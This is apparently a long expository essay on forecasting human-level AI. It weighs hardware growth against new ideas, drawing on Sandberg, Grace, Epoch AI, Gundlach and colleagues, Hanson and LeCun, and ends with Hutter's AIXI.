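Twelve years earlier, Yudkowsky had given hardware a much larger role. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) discussed a "seed AI", a program that people write only up to the point where it can improve itself. He expected it to get stuck on its architecture, meaning how its program is organised, because an AI that does not understand this can make its existing parts run faster but cannot design new ones. He cited as a precedent EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb but could not program itself for new subjects.

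This bottleneck was a gap in the AI's understanding of itself. He thought raw computing power might influence the outcome as much as architecture did. Sceptics, he noted, usually assume as much hardware as anyone wants and ask whether people would know how to use it. He asked instead how much computing power it would take to create a seed AI. Nobody knew how the brain wires itself, so a clumsy imitation might need a hundred times the brain's computing power. If human programmers were more efficient than the brain's wiring process, a tenth of the brain's power might be enough. He guessed that even a seed AI that stalled at the human level would break through within ten years.

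By 2008 Yudkowsky was attacking the hope of building a mind without understanding one. In blog posts that year he argued that ignorance of how intelligence works is a fact about the people who are ignorant, and that a technique gains no power from being mysterious to its users. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. This was more a change of emphasis than a complete reversal, since the 2010 paper still listed faster hardware among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked, along with enormous datasets, bigger research budgets, better learning algorithms and findings from neuroscience.

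### The serial bottleneck

Shulman and Sandberg doubted that hiring more researchers would solve a shortage of ideas in AI. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, compares 10,000 people working for one year with 1,000 people working for ten. Both groups put in 10,000 years of work, but the larger one would probably achieve less, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Experiments also take time to design and run, and researchers often cannot choose the next one until they have the results of the last. Sandberg calls these constraints serial bottlenecks.

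A standard formula from parallel computing, Amdahl's law, shows how strong the effect can be. Let s be the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, and N the factor by which the workforce grows:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s were 20%, for example, the 10,000 researchers would work 3.6 times as fast as the 1,000, finishing in 2.8 years what the 1,000 did in ten. No number of researchers could do it in less than two years. Shulman and Sandberg did not estimate s, and nobody else in the debate had measured it.

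Their evidence was that computer science had grown since 1970 without a matching gain in machine intelligence. Diminishing returns would produce the same pattern. If each advance is harder than the last, a growing workforce can make steady or even slowing progress even though every additional researcher helps. If the field suddenly doubled in size, progress would speed up noticeably under diminishing returns but barely change under a severe serial bottleneck.

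Sandberg expected progress in AI to be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable. The need to work in sequence explains only the slowness, because a serial process can be predictable. Whisky that has to mature for twelve years will be ready on a known date however many people work at the distillery. The unpredictability comes from a separate assumption, that the inventions AI needs are rare and nobody can tell when the next one will come.

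### Objections to the insight bottleneck

That assumption is less secure if the missing insights are numerous and small. Suppose that human-level AI needs a single idea, that the chance of finding it is the same every year, and that the average wait is fifty years. The wait then has an 80% chance of lasting between 5 and 115 years. Now suppose that it needs ten smaller ideas in sequence, each with an average wait of five years. The average total is still fifty years, but the 80% range narrows to between 31 and 71 years, because long and short waits partly cancel out. Moore's law is an example, since chip makers needed many clever ideas to sustain it, but progress still followed a smooth curve. The difference between grind and insight therefore depends partly on how many ideas a goal requires.

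This weakens the claim that the arrival of AI is unpredictable in principle. Forecasters in 2010 still could not date it, because they did not know how many ideas were missing or how quickly researchers were finding them.

There might also be several ideas, any one of which would be enough. Armstrong and Sotala raised this possibility but said that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it. If one particular idea is needed and has a 1% chance of being found each year, the chance of having found it reaches 50% after about 69 years. If any one of five independent ideas would be enough, each with the same 1% chance, it takes about 14 years to reach 50%.

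A second objection is that hardware speeds up the search for insights. Sandberg's summary lists the evolution of new algorithms and the use of larger datasets among the things better hardware had made possible, and adds that the spread of computers had drawn more clever people into the subject. Faster computers also shorten experiments. A computer ten times as fast can finish a ten-month experiment in one month, while hiring ten more researchers would not shorten it. But hardware helps less the more time researchers spend between experiments working out what to try. If that takes up half of each cycle, even infinitely fast computers would only double the pace.

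The most awkward objection is that "insight needed" may only be a label for ignorance. People who don't know how to solve a problem will feel that an idea is missing even if persistent work on existing methods would solve it, so the feeling isn't evidence that a new idea is needed. The claim is easier to test when someone names the idea. Armstrong and Sotala cited the physicist David Deutsch, who held that nobody could build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. An AI built without one would prove him wrong. Most versions of the argument named no idea, which made them much harder to refute.

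Armstrong and Sotala would accept a grind forecast only from someone who had made a good case that AI needs nothing but grind. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who offers a date, but it does not show that known methods would fail, and nobody in this period had shown that. The argument gave good reason to be uncertain about the date and much weaker reason to expect a late one. When a questioner asked Armstrong whether he meant that AI would come later than people thought, he said the uncertainty ran in both directions, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow.

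### Forecasting an insight

McCarthy had expressed the same uncertainty in 2002, when he wrote that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500. A forecast tied to a hardware threshold is much narrower. Someone who expects computers to match the brain between 2020 and 2035, and the software to follow within ten years, puts nearly all of the probability between 2020 and 2045. That forecast has failed if 2045 passes without human-level AI.

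The simplest model of waiting for an insight is a constant chance of finding it each year. If that chance were 1%, a figure used here only as an illustration and not anyone's estimate, the probability of still having no AI after 69 years would be 0.99^69, or almost exactly 50%. An 80% range for the wait would run from about 10 years to about 230. After forty years without success, the chance of AI within the next 69 years would still be about 50%. AI could arrive in any year, and its absence by a given date would never conclusively refute the forecast.

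People can still learn from waiting if they are unsure what the yearly chance is. Someone might start out thinking 1% and 5% equally likely. Thirty years without AI would have a 74% probability if the yearly chance were 1% and a 21% probability if it were 5%, so after those thirty years the person should be about 77% confident that it is 1%.

In 2012 Armstrong gave his own 80% range as roughly 5 to 100 years. If he meant to leave 10% on either side, a constant chance of 2.2% a year would produce almost the same range, with even odds after about 31 years. Chalmers's numbers also fit a constant yearly chance. If it reaches 50% by 2100, it gives only about 21% by 2040, low enough that human-level AI by then would surprise him.

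People who made predictions seemed more confident than this. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year and found that the predictions were often fifty years apart. About a third placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

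They also concluded, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on general AI fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. After the correction, the predicted dates still tended to be a couple of decades away, although each group contained few predictions.

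Critics often mock human-level AI for always being twenty years away. Someone who thinks the chance of achieving it is the same every year could consistently keep giving that estimate. But a 50% chance within twenty years implies a chance of about 3.4% a year. At that rate, the probability of getting from 1950 to 2012 without human-level AI was only about 12%, which is evidence against the rate but doesn't rule it out.

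### The Uncertain Future

In 2009 the Singularity Institute released The Uncertain Future, a web tool that let people combine their beliefs about hardware and insight. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented it as a remedy for futurists' habit of telling one vivid story and becoming too confident in it. Users entered probability distributions for several quantities, and the tool calculated the chance of human-level AI in each year up to 2070. Two people who disagreed about the date could then find out whether they disagreed about chips, neuroscience or something else. Many users discovered that they had given the future they considered most likely a probability of less than half.

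The tool allowed for two routes. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined "neuromorphic" AI as a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence even if its programmers did not fully understand how it worked. Non-neuromorphic AI would come from a theory of intelligence. The first route depended heavily on hardware, but hardware alone was never enough. *A5 Math*, one of the tool's technical pages, gives the formula:

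P(brain-like AI by year t) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by t)

The tool calculated the hardware term by multiplying the computing power a dollar would buy by the budget of the best-funded project, then comparing the result with the computing power a brain model would need. Users supplied estimates for all of these and for the year when Moore's law would end.

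For the second route the tool did not break the problem into parts. Users simply entered a curve for when AI based on a theory of intelligence would arrive. As *A6 Math* explains, the tool then combined the two routes:

P(AI by t) = P(brain-like) + P(theory-based) − P(brain-like) × P(theory-based)

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both routes succeed. Suppose a user gives 90% to AI being possible in principle, 80% to enough hardware by some year and 30% to enough knowledge of the brain. The first route then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%. If the second has a probability of 20%, the combined figure is 37%. Making the hardware certain raises that only to 42%, because the 30% for knowledge of the brain still limits the first route.

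Both formulas treat the estimates as independent, though the site's makers acknowledged that they are not. For example, if a working brain model had to copy every neuron, it would need both more computing power and more neuroscience. Assuming independence can make the result too low or too high. If two conditions are both required and each has a 50% chance, the assumption gives a 25% chance of meeting both, but the chance is 50% if they always occur together. For two alternative routes with the same odds, it gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but the chance is only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. The published formula also did not apply the user's answer about whether AI is possible in principle to the second route, so someone who answered that it was impossible would still get a positive chance of AI unless they also lowered the second curve.

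Users who had no view about theory-based AI could load ready-made curves, which the site's makers had based on published remarks. The Hofstadter curve shows a probability of about 18% by 2070 and 50% by around 2098. The McCarthy curve reaches 50% around 2150 and shows less than 1% for the first five years, although five years was one of the two figures he had mentioned.

Moravec's prediction of fully intelligent robots before 2050 was on the same list, with a probability curve that reaches 50% around 2040. His view fitted neither route well, since he expected AI to come from programs that learn on cheap computers, without a detailed copy of a brain or a finished theory of intelligence. In the tool, cheaper hardware could speed up only the brain-copying route, so users who agreed with Moravec had to work out its effect on the other route themselves and move the curve by hand.

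## Whether AI progress has come from computing power or from new ideas

Users of The Uncertain Future had to guess how much an increase in computer speed would help people looking for a theory of intelligence. Researchers can find some evidence in the history of computing by comparing how fast programs improved at chess or image recognition with how fast hardware improved in the same years.

### Chess and the billionfold gain

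For their 2010 talk, Shulman and Sandberg compared how much hardware and software had contributed to AI progress. They found that better hardware had helped, though in many domains only weakly. According to Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, better software often produced bigger jumps. Their broadest evidence was that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, but machine intelligence had not increased nearly as much.

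That comparison lacks a common scale, since nobody can say what a billionfold gain in intelligence would look like. Chess has one, the Elo rating, on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 75%. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for MIRI, describes a 1970s experiment in which Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other, varying only how far ahead they searched. Each extra level of search added about 200 points, and by a separate estimate each level requires a computer about six times as fast. At that rate, a billionfold speed-up adds between eleven and twelve levels, or about 2,300 points, which is roughly the distance from a beginner to a world champion. The real gain would be smaller, because Thompson found that extra levels added less above 2,000 points. Even so, a billionfold gain in hardware could account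 for most of that climb, though nobody would call the climb a billionfold gain in skill.

### Six kinds of algorithm

Katja Grace wanted to know how fast algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, improve apart from hardware. Where she could, she estimated the total progress in a field and subtracted the gain expected from better hardware. In 2008 a Swedish group that rates chess programs switched to computers with four times as many cores and processors twice as fast, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. On identical hardware, the best program of 2006 rated about 200 points below a later version of itself. Hardware and software both clearly mattered, and they seemed to contribute about equally over four decades, though Grace called the estimates very noisy.

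| Field | Rate of improvement | What hardware contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Little, since each competition fixed the hardware |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half, in examples that probably flatter the algorithms |
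| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, since the computing power spent rose about 10,000-fold |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation where some quantities must be whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, since the tests held hardware fixed |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | Not separated |

Overall, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Progress was also fairly smooth from year to year, which counts against Sandberg's view that algorithmic inventions are too rare to predict, at least for problems like these. But the programmers in most of these fields knew exactly what a solution looked like, so their work was closer to routine hard work than to a search for a missing idea.

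In the satisfiability competitions, the types of random problem that had taken less than a second to solve mostly took longer at the next contest, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds took, on average, about an eighth as long. A better algorithm may greatly speed up work on large problems without helping on small ones, so the measured rate of progress depends on the problem size someone picks.

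Grace also warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest. In one popular example, computers solved a production-planning problem 43 million times faster after fifteen years. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. She thought somebody had very likely chosen this example to show large speed-ups. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at more than a hundred families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware.

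Machine learning, now the most important area, looked unpromising. The accuracy of programs that work out the grammar of a sentence rose only from 90% in 1992 to about 93% in 2008. AI Impacts later cautioned that Grace's findings stop in 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up since.

### Hanson's explanation

Hanson, who quoted from a draft of Grace's report, found it odd that algorithms and hardware should improve at nearly the same rate, since a few huge companies make chips while algorithms come from scattered programmers who copy one another. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* he looked for a common cause. He preferred the explanation that programmers always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to try them. As machines get faster, people test more of the ideas, and some beat the best existing method. He also considered whether all digital technologies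 improve quickly, but he could think of many that don't, and whether better algorithms drive chip design, but that didn't match what he had heard. He later added another way hardware might drive progress in algorithms. People may already know a better algorithm with such a high fixed overhead that it is worth using only on a bigger machine.

If Hanson was right, Grace's split understates hardware's contribution, because hardware also produced much of the progress that she counted as algorithmic. The matching rates alone are weak evidence for this, because the number of programmers was also growing and could have driven the algorithmic progress. Hanson offered a better test. Single processors had nearly stopped getting faster, while chip makers kept adding processors that work side by side. He therefore predicted that algorithms able to divide up their work would keep improving at the same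 rate, and that others would improve more slowly. AI has fit his prediction, since its most successful methods run on thousands of processors at once, but one field is a small sample for a claim about algorithms in general.

He concluded that governments should subsidise research on hardware rather than on algorithms, because the algorithms would arrive anyway, if a little later. He also thought the idea left less room for an AI to make huge gains by rewriting its own code.

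### The image-recognition result of 2012

Machine learning had already begun to speed up when Grace's report came out. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program got five guesses per photograph. The Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet, was wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up on 26.2%. In an email that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis said that AI usually shows diminishing returns, but he called a recent triumph of Hinton's, apparently this one, a startling exception.

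AlexNet used an old method. It was a convolutional network, a neural network that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, and Yann LeCun had trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. The team trained AlexNet for five or six days on two graphics cards built for video games. The 1.2 million training photographs came from ImageNet, whose makers had paid people on the internet to label pictures. The team also used some recent tricks. They gave the artificial neurons a simpler response rule, which made a small test network learn about six times faster. They also used dropout, which switches off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, to keep the network from simply memorising its examples.

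Someone who believes in hardware can point out that AlexNet's central idea was 23 years old by the time computers were fast enough to use it. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. A typical computer of 1998, which Moravec put at 500 million instructions a second, would have needed about a billion seconds, or more than thirty years. The AlexNet team wrote that its results should improve simply with faster graphics cards and larger datasets.

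Someone who credits new ideas would answer that the other contestants had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, yet lost by eleven percentage points. On this view, they lacked a reason to choose neural networks and the knowledge of how to train a large one.

The team's own tests partly explain the improvement. A single network of theirs had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the answers of five networks lowered it to 16.4%, and adding two more that had trained on a larger collection lowered it to 15.3%. So about three of the eleven points came from running more networks on more data. The other eight came from one network, and they can't be divided among its ingredients because it needed the old method, the cards, the photographs and at least some of the tricks all at once.

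The timing is more informative. Nvidia made its graphics cards easy to program for general-purpose computing in 2007, the ImageNet dataset appeared in 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In the narrow field of image recognition, the software followed within about five years of suitable hardware, as one would expect if the claim of hardware sufficiency were true. But this is a single case, and people remember it because it worked.

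After AlexNet showed in 2012 that deep learning worked, better algorithms quickly reduced the computation it needed. Researchers at OpenAI found that by 2019 people could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only 11-fold over the same period.

### How fast computing power and algorithms have grown

Training compute has grown far faster than Moore's law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. That compounds to about 1.3 million-fold in ten years, while doubling every two years gives a factor of 32. The rest of the growth came from specialised chips, longer training runs and, above all, much more money. Before 1990, according to Moravec, shrinking budgets had cancelled out falling prices. His forecast extrapolated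 the price of computing, but how much people were willing to spend turned out to matter more.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Researchers define it as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result takes a quarter of the compute it took last year, algorithms have improved fourfold. Training old and new methods side by side at full scale would cost too much, so most estimates rely on statistics about published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used this approach to estimate a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, which means the compute needed halved about every eight months.

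The research institute Epoch AI produced a newer estimate in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. They then related capability to training compute F:

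C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures the gain from more computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the computation needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. Measuring k required models that differed only in size, and only three families were suitable, each with four models, all from Meta's LLaMA series. One family implied progress by a factor of 4 a year, and another by a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the possible factors ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

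These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from each source. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 4.1, or 0.24 units of capability a year, and better algorithms and data add 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved, and algorithms and data account for a little over half of it. But Ho and colleagues could only estimate that algorithms add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or from a fifth to nine-tenths of the observed improvement. Grace's estimate of a third to a half lies inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any other estimate.

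Other methods have not narrowed the range. Anson Ho, who worked on both of these studies, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates he collected, including their margins of error, ran from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. His own guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He also reported an objection to his earlier work by the researcher Parker Whitfill. That work assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, it is hard to tell which of the two improved their models, and the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the one Ho had reported.

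Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures that each imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, and argues that the match is a coincidence. Two of the figures are for training a model and the third is for running one, and the cost of running a model can fall for other reasons.

### What the gains consisted of

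Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small language models, adding or removing one improvement at a time, and measured how much computation each saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, a model with all of them together needed only 7.9 times less computation than the old design. Even after the researchers allowed for improvements they had not tested, the total saving was less than a factor of 100, far below 22,000.

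They found most of the missing progress when they compared designs at different scales. The old design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models, can process all the words of a training passage at once. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The team estimated, by extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, that even an early form of Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

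One other change became more valuable with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to put most of any extra computation into bigger models. In 2022 a group at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. This correction contributed a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and everything else in the reconstruction contributed about 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally. For someone training a model with only 10^16 operations, the whole period might have brought a factor of 20, less than a decade of Moore's law.

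The largest model tested had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas leading models have many billions. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The result also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which tested whether newer methods gain more from scale and judged the effect negligible. The experiments deserve more weight on this point because Gundlach and colleagues could train both designs at every size they chose. Among published models, the later ones are usually also bigger, so statistics can hardly separate the effect of time from the effect of size. But the experiments show the trend only among small models, and the factor of 352 depends on the trend continuing in larger ones.

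Scale cannot explain all the progress either. Ho pointed out that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely cause. Beren had argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that computing power doesn't explain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training text with those from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of training text, then trained models on the different combinations. With 10^19 operations, six years of better text were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in computing power, and six years of better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were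 largely independent. Their models were small, and they suspected that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor material as well. They also thought that the 3.7 figure understates the recipes' contribution. Much research on model design aims to keep training from breaking down as models grow, which lets developers use more computing power but doesn't reduce the amount needed at a given size.

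AI risk thinkers of the 2000s barely discussed training data. Improving it fits Armstrong and Sotala's description of grind, since a team can filter a collection, train a small model on it, check whether the scores go up and try again. If much of the progress came from better data, then much of what looks like new ideas was patient trial and error, which faster computers sped up.

### Why the shares depend on the order

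Suppose that between two dates training compute grows a millionfold and researchers switch to a new method. The method is worth a factor of 8 at the small scale and 350 at the large one, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues report for the Transformer. The total improvement is 350 million-fold. If the researchers switch first and then scale up, the method contributes a factor of 8, or 11% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and computing power contributes the rest. If they scale up first, the method contributes a factor of 350, or 30%. The start and end points are the same in both cases, and no fact about the world makes either split the correct one.

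Measured rates of progress have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use one further improvement, worth a constant factor of two. The series shows no algorithmic progress from year to year when compared with ordinary Transformers, but about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, even though it adds no new ideas after the first model. All of that measured progress comes from growing compute. If the advantage over LSTMs rises with roughly the 0.35th power of training compute, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows each year by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6.

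When the value of an idea depends on scale, there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from ideas. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened without a particular idea or without more computation. Without the Transformer or any substitute, developers in 2023 would have needed about 350 times as much computation to get the same results, a delay of about four years if computation grew 4.1-fold a year. If training budgets had stayed at their 2017 level, the Transformer would still have cut the computation needed by a factor of about 77, but developers would have lost its further gains at larger scale and the gains from the extra computation itself.

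By these figures, someone in 2005 who relied on hardware trends alone would have missed an idea worth about four years of progress. An error of that size is serious in a forecast for a particular year but small in one that allowed two or three decades for the software. The calculation covers only ideas that people found, so it cannot show how long it would take to find an idea that human-level AI requires and nobody has had.

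### How much computing power it takes to find an idea

Hanson's explanation assumed that hardware limits the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. The 2020 advice on model size is a good example, since later researchers traced its mistake partly to experiments on models that were too small. More generally, a laboratory with little computing power may test and reject an improvement whose benefit becomes substantial only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small tests but would do better in large ones.

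In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 improvements that developers had used in two leading open models, and estimated how much computing power it had taken to discover them. The computation needed for the more demanding discoveries roughly doubled each year. Yet about half of the improvements could still have been discovered if no researcher had been able to use more than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

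Counting improvements equally can mislead when one or two produce most of the gain, but the most valuable one, the Transformer, took relatively little computing power to find. Google's researchers trained the original Transformers on a single machine with eight graphics chips, and the larger version took three and a half days. The Transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at the scale of 2017, so they could see its advantage without the computing power of 2023, though they needed far more than anyone had in 2000. This suggests that below some threshold of computing power nobody would have noticed the idea's merits, and that above it extra hardware mainly increased the idea's value.

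Economists now treat ideas as the product of several inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model algorithmic improvements as the joint product of human researchers, capable AI systems and computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, a laboratory that gains a thousand artificial researchers but no extra chips will soon have more ideas than it can test. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data and computing power, and how much their models contribute to research. By their rough estimate, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities seems to have made AI research about 9% more productive since the arrival of AI agents that write code. In their model, this gain would have to reach 15%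 before progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power, and they think the gain has been rising.

### Whether a key idea is still missing

Some prominent researchers still hold a version of the insight view. The best known is LeCun, whose convolutional networks made AlexNet possible. He argues that no amount of computing power will bring large language models to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly by predicting text. He thinks a human-level system must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of system than large language models.

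The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a narrower doubt, about whether AI companies are close to building a system that learns as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that the companies were building skills into their models one at a time, and that an industry supplied practice environments for tasks such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if they were close to such a system, because it could learn the skills on the job. He nevertheless called himself "explosively bullish" about the long term.

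Results since then are evidence against the view that current methods would soon stall. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues rated the hardest tests on their scale well above the ability of any existing model. One of these was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score on it was about 5% at its launch in July 2025 and several times as high by 2026. A critic who thought that language models could only recombine familiar text would not have predicted this improvement.

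It is weaker evidence against LeCun and Patel. Companies can most easily train a model on tasks like mathematics problems with definite answers, because a computer can check each attempt. Success on these problems does not show that the same system could learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience, or handle a physical task as well as a person.

Since late 2024 the leading models have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers train by rewarding correct results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though it also requires more computation for every answer. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend and found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Their method often detects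 breaks that aren't real, and this one came some months before the first reasoning models, but they thought the new approach had probably contributed.

Those who think progress depends on new ideas can count reasoning models as one that hardware trends did not predict. Those who think it depends on hardware can reply that rewarding success is one of the oldest ideas in AI, and that it began to work on language once the models were large enough. LeCun's claim about what is missing is at least specific enough to test. It would be wrong if a system that learned mostly from text, with rewards for correct answers, came to do the full range of skilled intellectual work. Patel's claim would be wrong if companies stopped paying for practice environments because their models no longer needed them.

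## How far computing power can replace understanding

Programmers can sometimes use computing power to make up for a missing idea. A chess program with a crude rule for scoring positions can play well if it searches far enough ahead, and a program with a better rule can play equally well on a slower machine. Yudkowsky (2006) extended this to AI as a whole in a chapter he drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that any technology that increases the available computing power lowers the minimum theoretical sophistication needed to build AI. He considered this bad news, since the extra power would not help anyone make AI safe. If he was right, a lot depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a given amount of insight.

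### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the trade-off claim is hard to deny. For any amount of computing power C, there is some set of methods that would produce human-level AI on a machine of that power, and each method requires its builders to understand certain things. Let U(C) be the least understanding that any of these methods requires. Someone with a faster machine can still use every method that worked on the slower one, so

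if C₂ > C₁, then U(C₂) ≤ U(C₁).

Large machines are harder to program than small ones, but programmers don't have to use all the processors. The inequality also holds however one measures understanding, which has no established unit.

The weak claim is safe because it fits almost any history. U might stay level through fifty doublings of computing power and then drop suddenly, or it might never fall below a high floor, in which case the insight bottleneck would remain however cheap computers became. The strong claim is that each doubling lowers U noticeably. Only the strong claim would let someone conclude from Moore's law that AI is getting easier to build every few years. Three extreme ways of building AI help to test the strong claim, since each uses a great deal of computation to avoid some kind of understanding.

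### Unlimited computation

With unlimited computing power, some problems become trivial. A machine could play perfect chess by examining every possible game. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that driving a car or surviving in the wild would not become trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, proposed a mathematical definition of the whole task of AI. He called the resulting agent AIXI and had first described it in 2000. It works as follows:

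1. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.
2. If the agent knew the rules of its environment, it could work out the result of every possible course of action and pick the best. Hutter thought this case unremarkable, since assuming that the agent knows the rules removes the difficulty.
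3. Because the agent does not know the rules, AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it perceives. It discards those that would not have produced the observations and rewards so far.
4. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This preference for short explanations comes from Solomonoff's theory of induction.
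5. For each action open to it, AIXI averages the future reward over all the remaining programs, using these weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

These steps contain no theory of vision, language or planning. Hutter argued that AIXI would nevertheless be the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The word "unbiased" matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that a badly chosen language can lock AIXI into a poor routine. Someone also has to supply a reward that tracks what people want, because computing power does not provide one.

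AIXI cannot run on any computer, however fast, because it must consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs these are. A computer could get closer and closer to AIXI's averages, but there would be no way to calculate how close it was.

Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. These programs are complete strategies for acting, whereas AIXI's were models of the environment. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Among the programs that it can prove do not overestimate, AIXItl picks the one with the highest estimate and takes its action. Since the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, a turn takes time of order t ×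 2^l.

At this rate, each doubling of computing power allows programs to be one bit longer. A century of doublings every eighteen months would add 67 bits, enough to store about eight letters. Kurzweil's lowest figure for the compressed human genome, 30 million bytes, is 240 million bits. So AIXI shows that very little understanding can be enough if computing power is unlimited, but it does not support the strong claim.

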